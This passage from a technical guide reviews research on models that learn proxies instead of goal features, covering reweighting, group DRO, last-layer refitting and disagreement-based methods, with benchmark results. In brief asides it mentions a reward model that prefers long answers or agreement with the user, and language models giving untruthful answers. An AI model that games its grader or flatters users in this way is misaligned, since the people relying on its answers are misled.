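The 2020 paper varies model size, not dataset size, but its bounds suggest what more data would do. If exceptions make up a fixed share s of the data, a dataset of N examples contains sN of them. The cost of using the proxy is then at most a + bsN, and the cost of using the goal feature is at least cN. Apart from the constant a, both bounds grow in proportion to N, so if bs is less than c, the proxy's cost remains lower however large the dataset becomes.

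Suppose memorizing an example costs 1 unit, exceptions are 1% of the data and the goal feature fails on 10% of all examples. Ignoring the smaller costs, the comparison is:

| Training set | Examples | Exceptions | Cost of using the proxy | Cost of using the goal feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 times as much data | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
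| Original, subsampled | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Larger set, subsampled | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Subsampling changes which cost is lower, but more data alone doesn't. The last row also shows that more data from the same distribution can help a developer who subsamples, because the balanced set grows with the number of exceptions. This is expensive, though. To add 1,000 short correct answers to its balanced set, the company would need about 100,000 more grades, and it would discard nearly all of them.

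This is an inference from a simple model, and it assumes the network can memorize all the exceptions. In the theorem, the number of noise features has to be large enough for the dataset. As the dataset grew, a network of fixed size would eventually have too many examples to memorize.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compares models with and without inputs specific to single examples, in a similar setting. Both learn the proxy first. Without those inputs, the exceptions continue to produce a loss, so the model shifts to the goal feature and gets new exceptions right. With them, the model uses the inputs to fit the exceptions, and the loss falls to zero before the model learns to rely on the goal feature.

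A model too small to memorize its training data may still follow the proxy when the goal is hard to detect. The small networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA with average loss still had worst-group errors above 50%. As in the earlier example with a noisy goal signal, following the proxy may give the best average result. A developer whose dataset is too large for the model to memorize might therefore still need reweighting.

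The inference also fails if the goal is difficult to learn but accurate once learned. Suppose a goal-based solution requires a fixed 500 units, because the rule is complicated, and then gets every example right. With 1% exceptions, the proxy requires 100 units at 10,000 examples and 10,000 units at a million. The goal requires fewer units than the proxy after 50,000 examples, so more data works, as it did for the Bayesian learner that initially favored the proxy. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a noisy goal feature, and that real networks might instead fail to use the goal because it is complex.

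As with the noisy goal signal, the developer therefore needs to know whether the model lacks skill or the input lacks information.

The theorem also becomes slightly harder to apply as the dataset grows, because it requires a slightly less noisy proxy. The proxy feature's variance can be at most about 0.0037 with 200,000 ordinary examples and 0.0026 with 200 million. Real networks differ from logistic regression in many other ways. For example, developers usually pretrain them and stop training early.

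Developers who measure a learning curve with s fixed, as described earlier, can test the inference by also recording accuracy on the training exceptions. If it stays near 100% while accuracy on new exceptions stays low, the model is probably only memorizing the extra exceptions.

### Tuning, model size and pretraining

Developers can narrow the gaps between these methods considerably by tuning, or trying different training settings and keeping the best. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each of four datasets, and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is separate data used only to compare models. One of the datasets, CivilComments, contains online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a proxy for toxicity.

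| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Points lost if tuned by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 15.6 |
| Reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 17.2 |
| Subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 14.9 |

Average-loss training reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 41.1% in the 2019 experiments with standard settings. Poor worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the data is inadequate. The developer may just have trained for too long or chosen the settings by average accuracy. But this tuning requires a validation set with group labels, and every method did much worse without one.

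The results also support subsampling when computing time is limited. A pass over the data took 5 minutes with subsampling, compared with 33 for reweighting and 39 for group DRO. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, while reweighting lost 12. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that developers should question the advice to "just collect more data" when they care about the worst group.

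That conclusion may not hold generally, because the networks were pretrained on large datasets and may have needed few examples to learn the remaining task. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may be too easy, or that reweighting may make poor use of the full data. On MultiNLI, subsampling scored 9 points below group DRO. Only about 7% of the training pairs there have a negation in the hypothesis, so a model has much else to learn, and subsampling would discard more than 95% of the data.

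Reweighting can resemble subsampling if training stops early, because the program has drawn the exceptions repeatedly but hasn't yet reached many of the ordinary examples. Idrissi and colleagues estimate that the model has seen 44% of the majority images in CelebA after three passes. But by their formula, a program that draws equally from the four groups should reach 44% after about one pass and exceed 80% after three, so the resemblance may be weaker than they suggest.

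Making a model larger doesn't always increase its worst-group error. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained networks of many sizes to minimize average loss until they fitted almost all of the training data. Larger pretrained models did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Size made little difference on CelebA, or for networks without pretraining, which did worse overall.

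These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that increasing model size is harmful under reweighting and makes little difference to the worst group under average loss. Both teams found that average-loss training is worse for the minority than methods that use group labels. Pham and colleagues also found that a larger pretrained model can reduce the problem when the developer has no such labels.

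Whether a larger model helps can depend on how developers balance the data. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced labels instead of groups, for example by giving blond and non-blond people equal weight without considering gender. Larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst-performing group when the data was balanced the right way, but size made no difference or did harm when the data was unbalanced or balanced the wrong way.

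The improvement was up to 12% for models that could fit all the training data and up to 40% for those that couldn't. BERT never fit all of MultiNLI, and its worst-group accuracy rose greatly with model size. This is some evidence that models benefit more from extra capacity when the data is too complex for them to memorize, although the datasets also differed in other ways.

LaBonte and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy under label reweighting collapsed during long training on CelebA and CivilComments, until it was no better than without balancing. They think the models overfitted the rare group within the rare label, because training repeated those examples far more often than any others.

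Discarding data avoids this problem but can remove exceptions. In the Waterbirds dataset, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, so subsampling to balance the labels reduces the 184 landbirds on water to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on two of three datasets by discarding only some of the common examples and reweighting the rest.

A more recent comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), suggests that these methods still only partly fix the problem. Group DRO improved results fairly consistently across datasets. On one artificial dataset, models got nearly all minority examples wrong before the correction and about half right afterwards, but their accuracy on majority examples fell.

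### Finding the minority without group labels

A developer who can't afford to label the proxy in every training example can use the mistakes of a briefly trained model instead, as in the earlier method for listing likely exceptions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, call these mistakes the error set E and give them extra weight when they train a second model, with the loss:

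L = λ × Σ ℓ_i over the examples in E + Σ ℓ_i over all the others

They choose λ, the extra weight, by trying several values. If λ is 50, each mistake counts as 50 examples.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. On CelebA, the error set had around 14,000 images and contained about 95% of the blond men, who made up 9% of it. On MultiNLI, examples from the worst group made up 2% of the error set, not much more than their 1% share of the data.

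The other examples in the error set can also help. Waterbirds on water agree with the proxy, but waterbirds are rare in the dataset, and the first model often gets them wrong. When Liu and colleagues removed waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced every example in the set with a random one from the same group, accuracy hardly changed. The method therefore seems to work by correcting the proportions of the groups, not by finding especially informative examples.

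Across four datasets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between average-loss training and group DRO, but it lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Its advantage over average-loss training was much smaller in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, where its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1%, compared with 73.5% for well-tuned average-loss training and 76.2% for simple reweighting by label.

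On the company's data, the method would have the same weaknesses as selecting levels by regret. It would give extra weight to grading errors and could miss the answers that fooled the grader.

Just Train Twice needs group labels for a validation set but not for the training set. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Settings that give the best average accuracy tend to have weaker regularization and longer training, which also make memorization easier.

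The validation set can be small. 119 labeled images were enough on Waterbirds, though performance dropped to 76.0% with half as many, and 993 were enough on CelebA. If blond men were as rare in that CelebA set as in training, only eight or nine images showed one, so the result may have involved some luck. A developer could get a more reliable measurement with little extra work by searching for exceptions to include.

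Newer methods have reduced the need for group labels more in training data than in validation data. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights each example individually, using group labels only for the validation set. It reports matching or exceeding several methods that use group labels for the full training set. *SAGE* (2026) lists a method that uses no group labels and gets 88.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds, close to the 89.9% for group DRO.

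Claims that a method needs no group labels should be checked against how the researchers chose the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group information to make that choice, including those designed to train without it.

Accuracy on the worst label can sometimes replace accuracy on the worst group. LaBonte and colleagues used it to choose among their ways of balancing the data, and on all three datasets they tested, it led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy would have. This may work because the rare group often has a rare label, as blond men do. It would be less useful to the company, whose exceptions are split equally between passes and fails, so a model that followed length would get 98% of each label right.

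## Find out whether the model has learned the goal feature but ignores it

A model that gets new exceptions wrong may be unable to detect the goal feature, or it may detect the feature but rely more on the proxy. A network that can't tell a duck from a sparrow needs to learn the features that distinguish them. If it can tell them apart but still classifies them by the background, it may only need different weights in its final layer, which take much less data to fit.

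### Refit the last layer

Most classifiers end in a linear layer. The rest of the network turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. To find out what the features contain, a developer can take these steps:

1. Train the network as usual and measure its worst-group accuracy on new examples.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, so that the features no longer change.
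3. Gather a small set with equally many examples from each group, preferably ones the network hasn't trained on.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the features of these examples by logistic regression.
5. Measure worst-group accuracy again on test examples that neither stage used.

Suppose a network computes a goal feature g and a proxy feature p, each +1 or −1, and its last layer adds them as g + 3p. When the two disagree, the output follows the proxy, so the network gets all of these exceptions wrong even if g is always right. A new last layer trained on a balanced set, where p matches the label only half the time, gives p a weight near zero because p doesn't help predict the label. The network then gets the exceptions right.

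Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar arrangement in networks trained on Waterbirds. The score for a picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Refitting the last layer, which they call deep feature reweighting, raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. In one network with poorly chosen training settings, it rose from 24.1% to 88.0%, so very low accuracy on exceptions doesn't mean the features are bad.

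The balanced set for Waterbirds had only about 500 images, while the network had 2,048 features. A layer with that many weights can easily memorize 500 images, so the researchers added a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, and averaged ten layers fitted to different balanced subsets. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%.

### Perfect and imperfect proxies compared

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how often the background matched the bird in training. They trained each network with average loss and tested it on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against plain grey:

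| Training images where background matches bird | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Removing the last 5% of exceptions, about 240 images, lowered accuracy by 35 points when the background was present but did not lower it when the background was absent. The exceptions therefore affected how much the network relied on the background, but not how well it could recognize birds.

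However, some of the errors on ordinary pictures must have another cause. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 75.2% on pictures with backgrounds, about the same as the network trained at 95%. It could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds, so unfamiliar or cluttered pictures seem to cause errors even without that association.

All of these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, so they may already have been able to recognize birds. To test networks without pretraining, the researchers made images with two halves. The top half, the proxy, showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the variant.

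With a perfect proxy, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three variants, but refitting the last layer gave high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, though not for the vehicles. When 1% or 5% of the training images contradicted the proxy, refitting gave high accuracy in all three variants, almost matching networks trained only on the bottom half of each image.

The results for the perfect proxy overstate how much the networks learned about the goal feature, because a network that has learned to tell 0 from 1 computes edges and curves that also help to tell a coat from a dress. To measure this effect, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves alone and then fitted a last layer to the two-part images. These networks got 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. Networks trained with a perfect proxy did better than this only on the digits, where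 they got 99%. Networks trained with 1% or 5% exceptions did better in every variant. This is clear evidence that networks learned the goal feature from data with a few exceptions, but for the perfect proxy, only the digits provide such evidence.

Another experiment used handwritten digits in five colours, with two digits per label. In training, each label usually had its own colour:

| Images where colour matches label | Worst-group accuracy before refitting | After refitting |
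|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

At 99.5%, the training data contained roughly 270 exceptions, but the network's worst-group accuracy was still zero, the same as with no exceptions. A developer therefore can't tell from a score of zero whether a proxy is perfectly correlated. The quality of the features fell much more gradually than the accuracy of the answers. These figures need the same caution as those for the clothes, because a network trained to recognize colours may also compute some information about shapes. The refitting also used a sizeable set of about 6,000 images in random colours.

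### Features from pretraining

A large gain from refitting shows that the features contain the goal in a form a linear layer can use, but not where those features came from. To find out, the developer can also fit a last layer to the pretrained network as it was before training on the task data, and compare the two results.

The ImageNet network got 88.7% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds before training on the Waterbirds training set and 92.9% after. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tried a larger network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same kinds of bird. It got 94.0% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a training method produces good features.

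Pretraining matters less when the task data is plentiful. Without pretraining, refitting reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds but 85.0% on CelebA, which has about 34 times as many training images. The CelebA network must have learned to detect hair colour even though under 1% of its training images showed blond men. On CelebA, ImageNet features alone reached 73.1%, and pretraining followed by training on CelebA reached 88.3%.

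The network can also learn something new from the balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues started with an ImageNet network, trained all its layers on the balanced data alone, and got worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Refitting only the last layer keeps the features fixed, but the new layer still learns from the balanced examples which features matter. A good result with a large balanced set therefore doesn't prove that the network was already close to the right answer.

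### What group DRO changes

Izmailov and colleagues used refitting to find out why group DRO, which trains on whichever group is doing worst, improves worst-group accuracy. It might produce better features, or it might give the same features better weights. They trained networks by both methods and refitted the last layer of each:

| Dataset | Average loss | Average loss, refitted | Group DRO | Group DRO, refitted | Balanced examples per fit |
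|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 532 |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 728 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% | 3,678 |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% | 8,444 |

The group DRO figures come from training that stopped early. On CelebA, group DRO was 47 points ahead before refitting and less than 2 points ahead afterwards. Refitting didn't improve group DRO's best runs on any of these four datasets, which suggests that their last layers were already close to the best possible for their features. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mostly by improving the last layer.

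The same seems true of early stopping. When group DRO ran to the end on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was only 66.3%, but refitting raised it to 90.4%. The network came to rely more on the proxy late in training but kept the information about hair colour. A strong penalty on the weights also improved the network's answers on CelebA but not its features. A developer who finds that a network has memorized its exceptions may therefore be able to keep most of the network.

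A model can learn better features and still answer poorly on exceptions. Across 78 networks trained on CelebA, those with higher average accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer. Before refitting, even the networks with the highest average accuracy got only 40% to 50% on the worst group. These networks differed in design and pretraining, not in the amount of task data. But if more ordinary data improves a model in a similar way, the developer may see little benefit on exceptions until they refit the last layer.

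### A few hundred balanced examples

The last column of the table is the size of the smallest group in each validation set multiplied by the number of groups. For example, the CelebA validation set has 182 blond men, so each fit used 182 images from each of four groups. "A few hundred" is right for the two image datasets, but fits on the text datasets used several thousand examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues needed even fewer examples on Waterbirds, where they refitted the last layer on 224 training images, with all 56 from the rarest group and 56 from each of the other three. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.2%. The network had already trained on these images, so the improvement came entirely from using them differently.

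It is usually better to keep some exceptions out of the main training. In another test, the researchers used the minority groups only to train the last layer, not the features. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 80.7% when the network had already trained on the same exceptions. A network can fit its training exceptions so closely that their features differ from those of new exceptions, and a last layer trained on those features then works less well on the new exceptions. On Waterbirds, the two approaches gave nearly the same result.

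*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* examines why refitting can help even when the held-out examples are an imbalanced subset of the training set. The researchers found strong evidence that most of the benefit comes from better balance between the groups in the held-out set. They had first suspected neural collapse, in which a network that trains for a long time gives all the training examples of a label nearly identical features. Two newer methods that don't explicitly balance the groups do so indirectly, one of them by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss.

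For the company with graded answers, a set as large as the Waterbirds one would have 133 answers in each of four groups. Short answers that passed and long ones that failed each make up 1% of its data, so it would need about 13,300 ordinary grades to find enough of both. It could instead commission 266 of these exceptions and take the other 266 answers from its existing data. None of these experiments tested what the same network would do with many more ordinary examples, so it is an inference that balanced data would work better than buying more ordinary grades. The inference is plausible because 224 images already in the Waterbirds dataset closed most of the gap.

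Refitting also lowered average accuracy on the original mix of groups, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, because the proxy had helped the model classify ordinary examples.

### When the goal feature is too noisy

*Freeze then Train* explains why a network may fail to keep a usable goal feature when that feature is noisier than the proxy. The analysis uses a two-layer linear network and unlimited training data. In training, the best predictor gives the goal feature a share of the weight equal to

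α = (proxy noise) / (goal noise + proxy noise)

where each noise is a variance. If the goal noise is 1 and the proxy noise is 4, α is 0.8. If the two are swapped, α is 0.2.

Suppose the network has a single feature, made up of 0.2 parts goal and 0.8 parts proxy. Refitting can only multiply this mixture by a number. Multiplying it by 5 restores the goal to full strength but raises the proxy's part to 4, which is noise once the proxy no longer predicts the label. The best multiplier balances these two effects but still leaves large errors. Since the analysis already assumes unlimited data, more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

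The researchers tested this on Waterbirds by flipping labels until the bird predicted the label less reliably than the background, which stayed wrong 5% of the time. They compared refitting after training on Waterbirds with refitting the original ImageNet features. Training on Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when no labels were flipped, but reduced it when 6% were flipped, and by 5.5 points when 10% were. On two-part images, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on which half predicted the label less reliably.

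Even with 10% of the labels flipped, refitting gave 87.6% accuracy on the Waterbirds worst group, so the network hadn't completely lost the goal feature. Pretraining probably helped. The researchers raised accuracy to 92.4% by extracting a quarter of the features from the pretrained network without using the labels and freezing them before training the rest.

In the company's data, the goal is less noisy than length if the network can judge correctness clearly from the text. If the network's judgment is only 90% accurate, as in the earlier example, training may produce features that mostly measure length.

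### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

Refitting has been less convincing on medical images. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used photographs of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones did. To balance the set held out for refitting, they pasted patches into some of its malignant images. The balanced set had 240 images, 60 from each of the four groups (malignant or benign, with or without a patch).

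| Group | Accuracy before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 21 points, but accuracy on benign images without a patch fell by 17. Much of this change may come from the balance of labels rather than from patches. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, compared with half of the balanced set, so the new layer would classify more lesions as malignant even if it used the same features in the same way. Average accuracy across the two groups without patches rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. A developer can check for this effect by also refitting the layer on data that balances the labels but not the proxy.

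After refitting, the network did best on malignant images with a patch, even though the patch should make those harder to classify. The new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones and to treat the pasted ones as a sign of malignancy. If so, the artificial exceptions introduced a new proxy, much as the added sentences did for BERT.

Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of each image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. The refitted layer still used some of the features that switched. Le and colleagues warn that the maps of active regions may be inaccurate and that their findings may not hold for other datasets.

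Izmailov and colleagues had a similar problem with chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung had already received a chest drain, and no healthy patient in the data had one. The researchers therefore couldn't build a balanced set, so they refitted the layer on all the held-out images. In the worst group, the probability that the network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%.

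Refitting the last layer can also leave much of a proxy in place on ordinary photographs. When an object's texture and shape conflict, a network trained on ImageNet classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the last layer on images whose textures a program had replaced. A network trained on such images from the start reached 81.4%. The goal feature, shape, was partly available in the frozen layers, but training the whole network on the altered images had a far larger effect.

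### Language models and reward models

The clearest results for text come from classifiers. On MultiNLI, where guessing would score 33%, a last layer fitted to BERT's features scored 37.4% on the worst group before BERT was trained on the task and 73.8% afterwards. BERT therefore learned most of the features the layer needed from ordinary task data, which was not the case on Waterbirds. DeBERTa-Large, a stronger model, went from 61.8% to 84.8%.

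Neither model was ignoring much of what it had learned, though. Before refitting, BERT was right 66.1% of the time on the worst group and DeBERTa-Large 81.2%, and refitting added 7.7 and 3.6 points. Using DeBERTa-Large instead of BERT improved accuracy on the worst group more than refitting BERT did.

In a model that writes text, the last layer chooses the next word, so a developer can't simply replace it with one that answers "correct" or "incorrect". They can attach such a layer as a probe to measure what the model represents, but even a successful probe doesn't change what the model writes. Researchers used probes this way on the models that gave untruthful answers in Bob's contexts.

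Reward models are easier to correct this way because they usually end in a linear layer that produces a single score. In the 2026 experiments, removing one direction from the reward model's activations reduced its preference for length, so length seems to have been partly separate from the other features. The same method failed for agreement with the user, so refitting might fail there too.

The company could test its reward model with 532 answers to mathematics questions, balanced by length and correctness and labelled by a calculator instead of the usual graders. Suppose the original model correctly judges 40% of new answers that are either short and correct or long and wrong. If refitting it on the 532 answers raises this to 85% while accuracy on ordinary answers stays high, the company should spend its budget on balanced examples. If accuracy stays near 50% on both the short correct answers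 and the long wrong ones, the features probably don't capture correctness, and the company needs a stronger base model or data that teaches the model to judge the mathematics.

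## What to do when no training example separates goal from proxy

When no training example contradicts a proxy, the minority groups are empty, and giving them extra weight changes nothing. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, measured how reweighting methods do in this situation. They removed every example that contradicted the proxy from three datasets, trained models in several ways and tested them on all groups. In their version of CelebA, the task was to tell whether a person's mouth was slightly open, and lipstick was the proxy. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

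| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Training for disagreement (DivDis) | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

Just Train Twice and group DRO often did better than average-loss training, even though the training data had no exceptions for them to emphasize. They may have helped by balancing the labels, since the remaining groups differed in size. On Waterbirds, both still did worse than guessing. The exact figures depend on the training settings, since average-loss training reached 38.4% in a similar Waterbirds test by Kirichenko and colleagues.

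The method in the last row had additional information, namely unlabeled examples from all the groups and 16 labels. Any remedy for a perfectly correlated proxy needs information from outside the training set, and the options differ in where they get it:

| Option | Outside information | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build contradicting examples | The developer's knowledge of the proxy | Writing or finding the examples | They introduce a new proxy or miss an unknown one |
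| Train models to disagree | Unlabeled inputs where goal and proxy come apart, and a few labels | Extra training | The models disagree about something irrelevant |
| Let the agent ask for help | An expert who is available during use | The expert's time | The agent asks too late |
| Use a language model as judge | The language model's general knowledge | Thousands of judgments | The judge shares the graders' blind spots |
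| Improve the labels | Expert checks or later outcomes | Expert time or a long wait | The old labels outweigh the new ones |

### Build examples that contradict the proxy

*Counterfactual editing* means changing only one feature of an existing example. Suppose one of the company's graded answers takes 300 words to explain why 17 × 24 is 408. An editor can change the result to 418, which makes the answer wrong but no shorter, or cut the answer to "408", which makes it short but still correct. Both edited answers contradict proxy A, "give long answers".

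Editing can also work for proxy B, "give answers the grader believes". The editor plants errors that graders are likely to miss, such as a wrong sign in the middle of a long derivation. The company then shows the edited answers to its usual graders. The goal and proxy B disagree on every answer that passes, and the company can add those answers to the training data as fails because the editor knows they are wrong. However, planted errors may differ from the errors in the model's own answers.

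*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) gives an idea of how many added examples a model might need. The training data are comparisons between answers, and the added examples are ties, in which neither answer wins. A tie between a long answer and a short one contradicts a preference for length. Without ties, accuracy was 71.0% on test comparisons where the proxies gave no information. Adding 100 carefully selected ties raised it to 80.2%, while reaching that accuracy without selection took 300. The full pool of ties gave 81.1%, so the 100 selected ties provided most of the benefit. On the original mix of comparisons, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2% with the full pool, because the proxies had been useful there.

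A model that relied entirely on the proxies would have started at 50%, so these models already followed the goal to some extent. The training objective also had a single best solution, and continuing to train a biased model led to the same result as training a new one from scratch. This isn't guaranteed for large neural networks, which may need more examples.

Developers can only edit examples to contradict proxies they have thought of, but training on those examples may also make a model less reliant on other proxies. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two visual question-answering models on images with misleading features. As the training set covered more kinds of misleading feature, the models got better at handling kinds it didn't cover. They also got worse on ordinary images.

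Instead of editing examples, developers can look for real ones where the goal and the proxy differ. For the chest X-rays where a drain was a proxy for a collapsed lung, they could collect images taken before treatment, when the lung has collapsed but no drain has been inserted. Real examples don't have the traces that editing can leave, like the pasted patches on the skin images, but they may take a long time to find. In a simulator, a program can edit the levels, for instance by moving the cheese.

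### Train models to disagree

If the labels fit two rules, a developer can try to learn both and choose between them afterwards. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, but the developer also has unlabeled photographs that include some cows on sand and camels on grass. DivDis, a method from Lee and colleagues, trains one network with two or more final layers, or heads. All the heads have to fit the labels, but the method pushes them to disagree on the unlabeled photographs. One head may then classify by the animal and another by the background.

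The loss has three parts:

L = Σ L_label(i) + λ₁ Σ MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σ L_mix(i)

L_label(i) is the ordinary loss of head i on the labeled data. MI(i, j) is the mutual information between the answers of heads i and j on the unlabeled data, which measures how well one head's answer predicts the other's:

MI(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the fraction of unlabeled photographs on which head i outputs a and head j outputs b. L_mix keeps a head from giving the same output for every unlabeled photograph, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two parts.

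Suppose each head answers "cow" for half of the unlabeled photographs. If the two heads always agree or always disagree, the mutual information between their answers is 1 bit. If one follows the animal and the other the background, and all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, the heads agree half the time and the mutual information is zero. The method penalizes constant disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same feature.

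A related method, D-BAT, comes from *Agree to Disagree* (2022). It first trains an ordinary model, which will probably learn the proxy. It then trains a second model to fit the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabeled inputs:

A = −ln [P₁(cow) P₂(camel) + P₁(camel) P₂(cow)]

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the two models give. If both are 90% confident that a photograph shows a cow, the penalty is 1.71. If one is 90% confident of a cow and the other 90% confident of a camel, it is 0.20.

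To choose between the heads, the developer labels a few of the examples on which they disagree most. With two heads and two possible labels, each correct label matches only one head's prediction, so a single labeled photograph of a cow on sand could be enough to choose. In an experiment with two-part images, one label was enough. Choosing examples at random requires more labels, because the heads agree on many of them. Lee and colleagues prove that 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ² random labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next. For two heads with error rates of 10% and 50%, and a 95% chance of choosing correctly, the formula gives 55 labels.

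In these tests, DivDis with 4 labeled examples had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA than two other approaches had with 128. One added contradicting examples to ordinary training, and the other refitted the last layer on a balanced set. The disagreement was essential to DivDis's performance, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 36.0% when the researchers trained two ordinary models independently and used labels to pick the better one.

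### The unlabeled data has to separate them too

If the proxy also matches the goal on every unlabeled example, nothing in the training pushes the heads to separate the two. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that accuracy should then fall to chance. So if the proxy matches the goal on every answer from a company's usual source, even a million unlabeled answers from that source won't help separate them.

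Accuracy also depends on how often the goal and the proxy disagree in the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis works best when they disagree on half the examples, and D-BAT when they disagree on all of them. Accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabeled data was far from the best mix. It also depended on the choice of network and pretraining, and the second-best choice was up to 20 points less accurate than the best.

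*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement. Its method, ACE, needs only a lower limit on how often the goal and the proxy disagree. If the developer sets this limit to 10%, ACE finds the tenth of the unlabeled examples on which the heads already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently only on those examples.

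Across six datasets, ACE with a limit of 10% did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the goal and the proxy disagreed on 10% of the unlabeled examples. With a limit of 50%, it did best when the goal and the proxy disagreed on at least half of the examples, but poorly when they disagreed less often. Developers can look for the right limit by trying several and noting where held-out loss starts to rise, though Daniels and colleagues call their rule for this somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the heads can learn to disagree about unrelated features.

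It is less clear how these methods handle several proxies at once. When four features all matched the label, Lee and colleagues found that four heads recovered them better than two did. But even with four heads, accuracy on the hardest feature was 53.4%, barely above chance. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from more than two hypotheses. If the goal is much harder to learn than several proxies, the developer may have no good head to choose.

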